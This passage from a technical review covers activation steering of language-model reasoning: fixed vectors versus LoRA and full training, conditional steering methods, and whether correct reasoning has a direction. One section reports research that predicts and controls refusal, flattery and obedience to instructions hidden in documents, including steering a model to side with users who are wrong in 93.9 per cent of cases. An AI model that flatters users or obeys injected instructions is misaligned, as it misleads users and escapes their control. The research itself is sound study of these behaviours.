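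The vector's effect on the information that attention passes along is even less flexible. The attention shares add up to 1, so adding v to every earlier token adds the same fixed amount to the result, however the model divides its attention. This explains why the second-last-layer vector in the Qwen model could bypass attention with so little loss in performance.

### How later layers loosen the limits

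Both limits apply to a single layer, but the effects of most steering vectors pass through many more. In most current models, the MLP multiplies pairs of numbers that it computes from the state. Suppose one pair is 2 and 3 for one input, giving 6, and 2 and −3 for another, giving −6. If a vector adds 0.5 to the first number in both cases, the products become 7.5 and −7.5. The same addition has raised one output by 1.5 and lowered the other by 1.5, which adding a constant directly to the outputs could not do.

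Adila and Cooper work this out for the whole MLP, whose output is

y = W_d (σ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

Here W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices, σ is a curved function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. To a first approximation, adding v to h changes the output by

W_d [ σ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g v + σ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u v ].

Although v is constant, it is multiplied by terms that depend on h, so the change varies from token to token. Retraining W_g and W_u gives the same expression with (δW_g)h in place of W_g v and (δW_u)h in place of W_u v. Steering before the MLP can therefore match that retraining if one vector satisfies both W_g v ≈ (δW_g)h and W_u v ≈ (δW_u)h for every token. A fixed vector will rarely do this exactly. Retraining W_d can also produce outputs in directions that steering before the MLP can't reach.

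Steering after the MLP avoids these difficulties, but the exact position matters. Each layer adds its MLP's output to a copy of the state that bypasses the MLP. According to Adila and Cooper, a method that edits only the MLP's output covers at most about 70 per cent of what fine-tuning changes in the layer's final output, and as little as 40 per cent in some layers. Editing the sum covers all of it. Sinii and colleagues steer at this better position, but with a fixed vector, which is the least flexible kind of edit.

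Adding the same vector to every token soon changes their states in quite different directions. In the follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues added a vector at the first layer of the Qwen model and compared each token's change in state with the average change at every later layer. The cosine similarity would have stayed at 1 if all the tokens had changed in the same direction. It fell to 0.8 after four layers, 0.54 after eight and 0.31 by layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer, where the model converts the state into words.

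The varied changes can also produce new query-key matches. If steering in an early layer has changed token i by δᵢ, a later layer's attention score includes δᵢᵀMhⱼ, which depends on both tokens. An early vector could in principle help the model match x to its own line and y to another, if the layers in between already compute something that distinguishes x from y.

If this account is right, fixed vectors should do worst near the output, where few layers remain to vary their effect. Cai and colleagues found this when they trained a vector at one layer at a time to reproduce the behaviour of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Vectors at lower and middle layers did well, but those near the output stopped improving early. LoRA and full training, restricted to the same single layers, worked at any depth. Gradients were about as strong near the output as at lower layers, so weak gradients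 don't explain the difference.

In the follow-up study, vectors at the last layer also scored much lower than those in the middle in both models. But its Qwen vector at the second-last layer still scored 36.9 per cent with sampling, compared with 35.1 per cent for the vector at the first layer. A single layer after the vector seems to provide much of the flexibility, and having 27 layers after it is not always better.

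### From a vector to LoRA to full training

A small LoRA is the obvious next step when a fixed vector falls short. Sinii and colleagues compared vectors with a rank-4 LoRA on one matrix in each layer, using models trained and tested on the same kind of problem:

| Model | Problems | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
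| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

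They also trained models on one set of problems and tested them on the other. Across all 16 combinations, vectors trailed full training by up to 6.9 points and LoRA by up to 3.1. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, LoRA closed less than half of the gap between vectors and full training, so the researchers overstate a little when they say that LoRA always bridges it.

Differences of a few points here may reflect the training settings more than what each method can hold. On MATH, both small methods beat full training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 7 and 9 points. Full training can represent anything that a vector can, so it must have stopped at a poor solution. The researchers' explanation is that changing fewer numbers protects the model from bad updates. The choice of training problems also matters. Vectors trained on DeepScaleR took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 70.8 per cent on MATH500, matching full training on the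 same data, while vectors trained on MATH took it to 65.3 per cent.

Cai and colleagues also tried a correction between a fixed vector and a rank-4 LoRA. It keeps a single direction but lets its strength vary with the state, which makes it rank 1. This improved results at all four late layers where they tried it. A fixed correction with the same number of parameters didn't, so the improvement came from varying the strength, not from the extra parameters. Raising the rank to 16 brought the score close to that of full training.

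The small amount of information in the rewards may explain why reinforcement learning needs so few numbers. Each attempt earns a 1 or a 0, so its reward carries at most one bit of information about which answers are right. In the follow-up study, the model made 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per step, and one pass through the data takes 314 steps. One pass therefore produces about 643,000 rewards, which carry at most 80 kilobytes of information. At two bytes per number, the vectors for Qwen2.5-7B take up 200 kilobytes, enough to hold all those rewards.

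Even 80 kilobytes is probably far more than the model needs to keep. The single vector that recovered 87 per cent of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-7B takes about 7 kilobytes. Enough space doesn't guarantee that a constant vector can express the right change, as the example with two inputs showed, but it removes one reason to expect failure.

Distillation gives the student much more to store, because the teacher's text provides a target at every token. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, a 4,000-token solution would provide 400 bits. At that rate, the collection of 3.2 million solutions mentioned earlier would hold about 160 megabytes, roughly 800 times the capacity of the Qwen2.5-7B vectors. Not all of it would be useful, but this may help explain why fixed vectors worked so much less well for Cai and colleagues when the teacher hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning.

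Image models show a similar contrast. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fitted vectors to imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered most of the model's gain, and a LoRA of the same size did no better. When the model had instead been trained on example images, the LoRA recovered more than the vectors did. Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning beat the fully trained models, so in that case the imitating vectors fell short because of how they were fitted, not because a fixed vector couldn't hold the gain. Cai and colleagues also trained their vectors by imitation, so a fixed vector may be able to capture some of the gain that theirs missed.

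## Choosing when to steer and in which direction

The most useful steering changes from step to step in a worked solution, as in the example of solving 3x + 5 = 20. Fixed steering can handle some of this variation because later layers change its effect from token to token, but it can't stop when it is no longer useful. Conditional steering can, as long as the program has a way to determine what steering would help with the next token. If only a model with reasoning training can determine that, developers still have to train one.

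### A base model guided by a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid uses this kind of guide. When the base model and a reasoning model disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector the program adds to the base model.

The researchers first needed a list of steps, so they had the reasoning model answer about 12,000 exam questions and averaged its activations over each of the roughly 430,000 sentences it wrote. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but this one had between 5 and 50, with at most three active for any sentence, so each feature worked like a category. Another language model named each category after reading sample sentences from it. Ten to 20 categories were usually enough.

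For the smallest reasoning model, the categories include defining symbols, recalling a known equation, doing arithmetic and declaring an answer. Another covers legal findings, presumably because the exam includes law. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, about 93 per cent of the categories matched between runs. The categories' names are less certain, since a person who named 15 of them without seeing the model's labels agreed fully with the model on eight and partly on six.

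The next step was to train one vector for each category. The reasoning model generated solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from MATH, and the base model predicted each next token in these solutions. Wherever its most probable token differed from the one in the text, the autoencoder assigned that position to a category. Training then adjusted the category's vector so that adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. This is a form of distillation that uses only the tokens where the two models differ.

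A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength. It takes the base model's state h and returns a number of zero or more for the chosen category c:

h' = h + α(h, c) · v_c

The network might return 0.3 for the checking vector if the base model is already close to checking its result, and 2 if the model is about to continue without checking. The network is much larger than the vectors it controls. With 15 categories and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, the vectors contain about 54,000 numbers in total, and the network contains about 1.8 million.

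Results varied between training runs, so the researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on 788 separate questions.

### Results for nine pairs of models

In the pairs where the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. In the distilled pairs, it recovered about 11 per cent. The hybrid also had to steer more often in the distilled pairs, as these figures for MATH500 show:

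| Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered | Most common category, as a share of steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
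| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% | Self-prompts such as "let me check" (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | Mixture | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

Since the program steers only where the models disagree, the third column also shows how much they differ. After reinforcement learning, the base and reasoning models still agreed on about 88 to 95 per cent of tokens. The most common categories of steering are also quite ordinary. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, there was little variety, as more than four fifths of the steering pushed the base model to restate the problem.

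Vectors trained with reinforcement learning had a high average but did worse on harder problems. At 32 billion parameters, the share of the gap they recovered fell from 94 per cent on GSM8K to 49 per cent on 1,000 held-out MATH problems. The likely reason is that competition problems require more correct steps. Unfamiliar material can't explain the drop, because the vectors were trained on thousands of other MATH problems and none from GSM8K.

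The prompts may also inflate the GSM8K figure. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base model and the hybrid received only the question. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. But a better prompt might also have closed some of the gap that the vectors closed. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 92.6 per cent on GSM8K with a chain-of-thought prompt and no steering.

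### How much comes from choosing the right vector

The preprint includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which of them matter. That version of the hybrid also had a general vector, trained on whole passages of reasoning and not on any one category. For Qwen2.5-32B guided by QwQ-32B, these were the scores on MATH500:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
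| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector, plus random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% | 100% |

The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points that the full hybrid gained. Using it doesn't require choosing between categories, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right move. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed vector can recover much of what reinforcement learning adds.

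The category vectors contributed the other 7.6 points, but only when the program chose them properly. Choosing them at random added one point, which is five problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. Replacing them with random vectors added even less. The full hybrid solved at least 33 more problems than any reduced version, so using the right vector at the right moment seems to matter, at least for this pair.

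### What the reasoning model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have reasoning skills and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one. The hybrid supports this conclusion only if the reasoning model supplies nothing but the timing.

Whenever the models disagree, the program has already computed the token that the reasoning model would write. Outputting that token each time would reproduce the reasoning model's answer and recover the whole gap, but we would learn nothing about the base model. The hybrid instead passes on only a category, such as "calculation", and leaves the base model to do the calculation. This restriction is sensible, but the categories convey more information than their names suggest.

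The researchers argued in the preprint that 15 vectors contain too little information to dictate answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the sequence of choices about which tokens to steer and which vector to use is different for every problem. In a 500-token solution with 6 per cent of tokens steered, choosing one of 15 vectors for each of the 30 steered tokens can carry about 117 bits of information. Choosing which 30 tokens to steer can carry about 160 more, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 needs only 10.

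The choices are unlikely to encode the answer, because nothing in the training encouraged such a code. A more realistic worry is that a disagreement between the models signals an error. Suppose the base model is about to write 7 × 8 = 54. The reasoning model's top choice for the last digit is 6, so the models disagree and the program steers. Even a vague push toward "calculation" may be enough to move the base model to its second choice, which could well be 6. The base model has then corrected an error that it might not have corrected alone. Detecting such errors is part of reasoning well, so calling this contribution "timing" understates it.

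The ablation is some evidence against this worry, since random vectors barely helped. But the preprint used a different trigger, and its program also tried several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so the reasoning model directly influenced the wording. In the published method, the strength depends on the base model's own state, which makes it a stricter test.

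One of the hybrid's best solutions in the published version is to a problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. It never proved that 17 was the maximum. Mathematicians know 8x² − 8x + 1 well as the extreme case in problems like this, so the model had probably seen it in pretraining and needed steering to retrieve it. The researchers say base models have this kind of ability.

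The hybrid still needs a trained reasoning model. Running one alongside a base model of the same size roughly doubles the compute per token, and the answers are usually worse than the reasoning model's own. The hybrid is useful for studying what reinforcement learning changes, but it is not a practical substitute for it.

### Why the distilled pairs did worse

Distillation may have taught the reasoning models to do things that the base models can't, in which case no choice of timing would be enough. Or the base models may be able to do these things, but the vectors fail to bring them out. In the preprint, the two smallest pairs, both distilled, responded weakly on MATH500. Venhoff and colleagues offered the second explanation for this, suggesting that steering directions might be less clean in small models.

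Size can't be the whole explanation. The distilled group includes models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning recovered 88 per cent of its gap on GSM8K. The training data may also have played a part. The solutions used to train the vectors stopped at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write much longer ones, so the training solutions may have included few examples of late checking or changes of approach.

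Other evidence favours the first explanation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning didn't. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors imitated reinforcement-learning teachers much better than other teachers. We would expect the low figure for distilled pairs if distillation adds something new, but a failure of the vectors could also have produced it.

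The researchers have narrowed their claim since the preprint. The preprint's headline result was a 91 per cent recovery for QwQ-32B, which they described as trained with verifiable rewards. The other four pairs all used distilled models and recovered between 3.5 and 58 per cent of the gap on MATH500, but the researchers still suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach smaller models when to use skills they already had. In the published version, they class QwQ-32B as trained with a mixture of supervised training and reinforcement learning, and add four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The claim about timing now rests on those four, and the 11 per cent figure gives little reason to extend it to distillation.

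### One choice per question: syllogisms

Other methods make this choice without running a reasoning model alongside. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of judging whether a syllogism is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its two premises. Language models tend to judge whether the conclusion is believable instead. A model may therefore reject a valid syllogism with a false conclusion, such as "All birds can swim; sparrows are birds; so sparrows can swim", or accept an invalid one with a true conclusion, such as "All dogs are mammals; poodles are mammals; so poodles are dogs".

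The researchers paired each of 2,780 syllogisms with a version that replaces the nouns with letters, so that only the logical form remains. At each of several middle layers, they trained a network to take the model's state after reading the ordinary version and predict a state typical of the lettered one. The program reads a new syllogism once to get this prediction, ĥ, and then reads it again while mixing the prediction into the residual stream:

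h' = (1 − α_t) h + α_t ĥ

The steering strength α_t rises steadily from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end. If a number in the stream is 4, its predicted value is 10 and α_t is 0.5, steering changes the number to 7. The target ĥ depends on the syllogism, so the steering direction does too.

Their main score penalises a model for relying on believability. It multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between questions where believability points to the right answer and questions where it misleads. A model that gets 90 per cent of the first kind and 60 per cent of the second has an accuracy of 75 per cent and a gap of 30 points, so it scores 52.5. The fine-tuning in this comparison used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA:

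| Model | Unsteered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

The paper also reports fine-tuned scores for three newer models, all within two points of their steered scores, but its description of the experiment mentions fine-tuning only the three models above, on one of three splits of the data. Steering therefore roughly matched fine-tuning here and clearly beat prompting. In French, Chinese and other widely used languages, steering with networks trained only in English also did about as well as fine-tuning. Both methods did much worse in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

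The success of steering may not come from more abstract reasoning, though. If the networks only translated nouns into letters, the steered models could not be more accurate than the original model was on lettered syllogisms. In English, all six were, by 4 to 17 per cent. One likely reason is that the training used the right answers. It pulled each prediction toward lettered syllogisms that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly, and away from ones with the opposite validity. The networks may therefore have learned to determine validity themselves and steer the model toward the answer. This would have been fairly easy, because the data contains only 24 logical forms and the researchers didn't hold any out for testing. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but it compares two ways of learning a narrow task from labelled examples.

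A syllogism also needs only one judgement, so the program can choose a single target before the model answers. Maraia and colleagues say they haven't tested problems with several steps. On a general exam, their steered models' scores fell less in abstract algebra and formal logic than in factual subjects, but there was no sign that steering for syllogisms had improved reasoning elsewhere.

### A strength that follows the model's state

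For longer answers, the choice has to change as the model writes. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed direction at each layer but calculate its strength from the current state h as c · h + b. This is much like the rule Heyman and Vandeputte used for style, except that the strength can be negative.

Hsu and colleagues computed the direction for each task from up to 200 prompts, labelled only for whether a concept is present. They then froze the direction and trained c and b to make the model reproduce ten example answers. For step-by-step mathematics, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote those ten answers, so the method still learned from a reasoning model, although it runs without one after training.

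On GSM8K, four instruction-tuned models averaged 76 per cent when the steering strength varied and 42 per cent when it was fixed. On tasks such as making a review sound positive, the two methods did about equally well. This roughly fits the timing argument, but the evidence is thin. Each task had only 50 test questions, and GSM8K results differed so much between models that at least one must have scored below 50 per cent even with varying strength.

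The main comparison also changed more than the timing, because the fixed method used one strength for every layer while the new method learned a separate rule for each. Another method, which uses a classifier to decide when to apply a fixed strength, did no better overall than steering all the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering all the time averaged 65.1 per cent over 11 tasks, the classifier method 67.7 and the new method 86.5. So choosing when to steer wasn't enough here, and much of the benefit may have come from training the strengths at every layer.

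When Hsu and colleagues replaced the computed directions with random ones and trained the steering strengths as before, scores on six tasks, including GSM8K, were competitive with those from the computed directions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method trains about 131,000 numbers, which is apparently enough to find a useful effect along almost any direction. For mathematics, the result is therefore little evidence for or against the existence of a meaningful "reasoning direction".

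Averaged over ten tasks, the method did better than a rank-1 LoRA trained on the same ten answers in three of the four models:

| Model | Fixed strength | Varying strength | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% |

The labelled prompts gave steering some information that LoRA didn't have, but labels cost much less than written answers. For a developer with only a handful of examples, this is a good result for steering. The result doesn't show how steering would compare with reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems, and Meta's or Alibaba's instruction tuning had already trained the models to work through grade-school mathematics.

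### Steering at moments of uncertainty

The model's own uncertainty could also help decide when to steer. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks how uncertain the model is about the next token each time the model starts a new paragraph of its reasoning. The program steers only if that uncertainty is in the top fifth of the values it measured in earlier solutions.

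The researchers used 200 mathematics problems to find directions. At each uncertain point, the model wrote 32 possible next steps, and a language model judged which ones made progress. The researchers then subtracted the average activation of the unhelpful steps from that of a helpful one to get a direction for that point. Finally, they grouped similar points and combined similar directions within each group into a few vectors.

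As the model writes a new solution, the program finds the group closest to the model's current state and picks one of its vectors at random, so that repeated attempts explore different routes. The program steers more strongly when the model is more uncertain. For example, uncertainty at the 90th percentile gives a strength of 0.9. The strength then stays the same until the paragraph ends.

The method uses no gradient descent, and it improved Qwen3 models that had already been through extensive reasoning training. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

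| Model | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, steered | Four attempts, unsteered | Four attempts, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 84.4% |

With one attempt per problem, the steered 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the unsteered model twice its size. Three of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so solving four more can raise a score by 13 points, but the gains appeared at every model size. They were largest with four attempts per problem, although a user would still need a way to identify the correct one.

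Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance fell most when they stopped matching vectors to the model's current state, which cut the smallest model's four-attempt score by about 5 per cent in relative terms. This is some of the best evidence that the right direction depends on where the model is in its solution. It also shows that a program can use the model's own activations to choose a useful direction, without running a second model.

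But the researchers tested their method only on models already trained to reason, and compared it only with other inference-time methods. It improved those models, though nobody has shown that the same vectors would bring a base model close to the performance of a trained one.

### Choosing by where the reasoning is heading

A program could also predict what the model is likely to do later. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviours such as refusal, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They cut off a model's answer after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. They then trained a linear probe to predict that frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence.

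Producing the data takes a lot of computation. The training set used 100 prompts per behaviour with ten answers each, so if an answer averages 50 sentences, the labels require half a million completions. The resulting probes predicted whether a behaviour was more likely than not with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour.

A second set of probes, trained only on finished answers where the behaviour had already happened, was much worse at predicting it during the reasoning, especially early on. This is a problem for computed vectors, which usually come from text that already shows the behaviour. A direction that separates finished flattering answers from honest ones may not be the one that matters while the model is still reasoning towards an answer.

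To control the model, the program generates several candidates for the next sentence, scores each with a probe, keeps the best and repeats the process for the following sentence. If the aim is to avoid flattery and the probe predicts chances of flattery of 70, 50 and 40 per cent for three candidates, the program keeps the third. This method adds nothing to the activations, so it isn't activation steering in the strict sense. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it could lower the rate of siding with users who were in the wrong from 69.7 to 13.8 per cent, or raise it to 93.9 per cent.

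Kortukov and colleagues compared choosing between sentences with a difference-in-means vector, but not with any kind of training. On the DeepSeek model, the two methods had similar effects at vector strengths that left most answers intact. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the vector had a stronger effect for three of the six behaviours but ruined almost every answer for the other three, while choosing between sentences still worked.

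All six behaviours are choices between two outcomes, and the researchers didn't measure whether the method makes reasoning more accurate. The same procedure could work on mathematics, with a probe that predicts whether a half-finished solution will reach the right answer. This would require the model's activations to contain that information early enough to be useful, and at least one of the candidate sentences to be a good next step.

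## Whether correct reasoning has a direction

A probe can detect whether a half-finished solution is going well only if the model's activations contain some sign of it. If they do, researchers could steer more directly by adding the direction for "going well" while the model writes. Most steering of reasoning instead changes habits, such as how often the model expresses doubt or how long it works. Researchers can change these habits quite reliably, and the model sometimes gets more answers right as a result. But that doesn't show that correctness has a direction of its own, since a model can score higher just by finishing before it runs out of tokens.

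### Steering doubt, backtracking and length

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on examples. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o label each part of the models' reasoning on 500 tasks. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the matching behaviour and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. The researchers measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, but not how many answers were right.

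*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured how far steering can change a model's doubt. The steering direction came from 35 points in a single solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to write something like "Wait". A trained network turned the activations at each point into a written description, which included a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, and a second network turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction away from doubt, which the program adds at paragraph breaks.

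Subtracting this direction makes the model doubt more. When the subtracted vector was a quarter of the size of the model's own state, the number of paragraphs expressing doubt rose from about 29 to 53 per solution and the output became 35 per cent longer, with no clear change in accuracy. At four times that strength, 55 per cent of the outputs hit the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

Steering can also change how long a model reasons. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of reasoning models just before they began to reason. They averaged these for each of five levels of problem difficulty and subtracted the easiest level's average from the other four. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. Adding their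 average made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them stop sooner, because it changed the score of the marker that ends the reasoning.

At moderate strengths, adding the vector raised five models' average scores on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The biggest gain on a single test was from 61.3 to 67.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME. That test has 30 problems, so the steered model solved fewer than two more on average. Subtracting the vector generally lowered accuracy. The gains are indirect. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake, but the vector contains no information about where the mistake is.

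### Why less reflection can raise the score

Other researchers have raised accuracy by steering the opposite way. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) subtracted a vector for reflecting and changing approach from the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. To compute the vector, they found 541 paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "verify" and restarted the model ten times from just before each one. The behaviour came back in at least eight of the ten runs for only 36 of the paragraphs, or 7 per cent. They computed the vector from those 36, which worked better than using all 541.

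With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, steering raised the score on MATH500 from 60.8 to 78.4 per cent. The average answer shrank from about 1,550 words to 1,010, and its reflection words fell from 39 to 11. Prompting the model to reflect less raised the score to only 67.2 per cent.

Much of this gain probably came from the steered model finishing more of its answers within the token limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model scored 18.2 per cent and the steered one 50.4. Sheng and colleagues report 82.8 per cent for the same model on the same test without steering, which is higher than the steered score with the 4,096-token limit. A more generous limit is the most likely explanation, though their other settings may also have differed.

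This explanation fits the results for SEAL, the earlier method that Zhuang and colleagues built on. In their tests, SEAL raised the score from 60.8 to 73.4 per cent. When Vitenko applied SEAL to Qwen3-1.7B on 400 MATH problems, it reduced token use by 19 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Unsteered solutions in Vitenko's MATH500 test averaged 5,602 tokens, so the token limit in that test must have been well above 4,096.

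Vitenko's own direction also reduced accuracy, and the loss was larger on harder problems. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Problems | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |

Steering didn't lower accuracy on the easiest MATH500 problems, but it lowered accuracy on the hardest by 8.2 points. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters, lost between 3.2 and 5.6 points on the competition problems. Random vectors of the same size didn't shorten the output, so the direction mattered. However, steering along it seems to have removed useful checks along with useless ones. On GSM8K, a prompt asking for a concise solution reduced token use by 35 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

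Either more or less reflection can therefore raise accuracy, depending on the model, the problems and the token limit. A direction toward correct reasoning would have to raise accuracy without depending on these conditions.

### A number game with known dead ends

To look for such a direction, Nwadike and colleagues built ChainSearch, a task in which a program can judge every step. It is based on the numbers round of the television programme *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move replaces two of the numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient, which must be a positive whole number. The player can go back to an earlier position and doesn't have to use all six numbers.

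In one of their training examples, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. It then goes back to the start and tries 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500. From there, 500 − 75 = 425.

The model can still reach the target of 425 from the position with 450 (3 × 10 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425), although Nwadike and colleagues describe that position as a dead end that the model can escape only by going back. Adding 50 to the 450 and then subtracting 10 would lead to a real dead end, because no combination of the remaining 3, 10 and 490 makes 425. The mistake may be confined to the example. If the program that labelled positions made similar mistakes, the results for individual moves would be less trustworthy, but the results for final answers would not change.

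The researchers trained a model with four layers and 3 million parameters from scratch, so testing many places to steer took little compute. The model learned the rules from about 7 million random searches, then learned to imitate about 808,000 solutions from a search program, including the program's abandoned attempts. It solved 71 per cent of new problems, none of which shared a target with the training problems.

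They labelled correctness in two ways:

- **Reachability** is whether the current position can still lead to the target without going back. It can change with every move. The position with 3, 10 and 490 is unreachable in this sense, and going back to the start makes the target reachable again.
- **Final-answer correctness** is whether the whole attempt ends in an expression that equals the target. It is the same for every position in an attempt.

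They also built directions in three ways. The first trains a linear probe to predict a label and uses the probe's weights as the vector. The second takes the usual difference of averages, between success and failure. The third, direct optimisation, trains a vector to make a correct final expression more likely, so it applies only to the second label.

### Reading correctness without being able to steer it

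The researchers measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score used earlier for calibration. Here it measures how well a probe ranks successes above failures, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe. For final answers, the probes scored well above 0.5 early in an attempt and about 0.94 by the end. The late score is less surprising, because by then the model has written most of its working and the probe may be detecting a solution already in the text.

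The researchers then steered the model at its attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. The directions had been most consistent there from one step to the next. They ran 256 test problems with and without steering and counted the final answers that changed. These are the largest improvements for two of the methods, and the result of steering every head with the probe's direction:

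| Direction | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Linear probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

If the model failed its usual 29 per cent of problems, it got about 74 of these wrong, so the best vectors fixed only about 7 per cent of its errors. Direct optimisation's net gain of two answers could easily be chance. So few answers changed that the result is roughly compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 3. The test could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one of 10 points.

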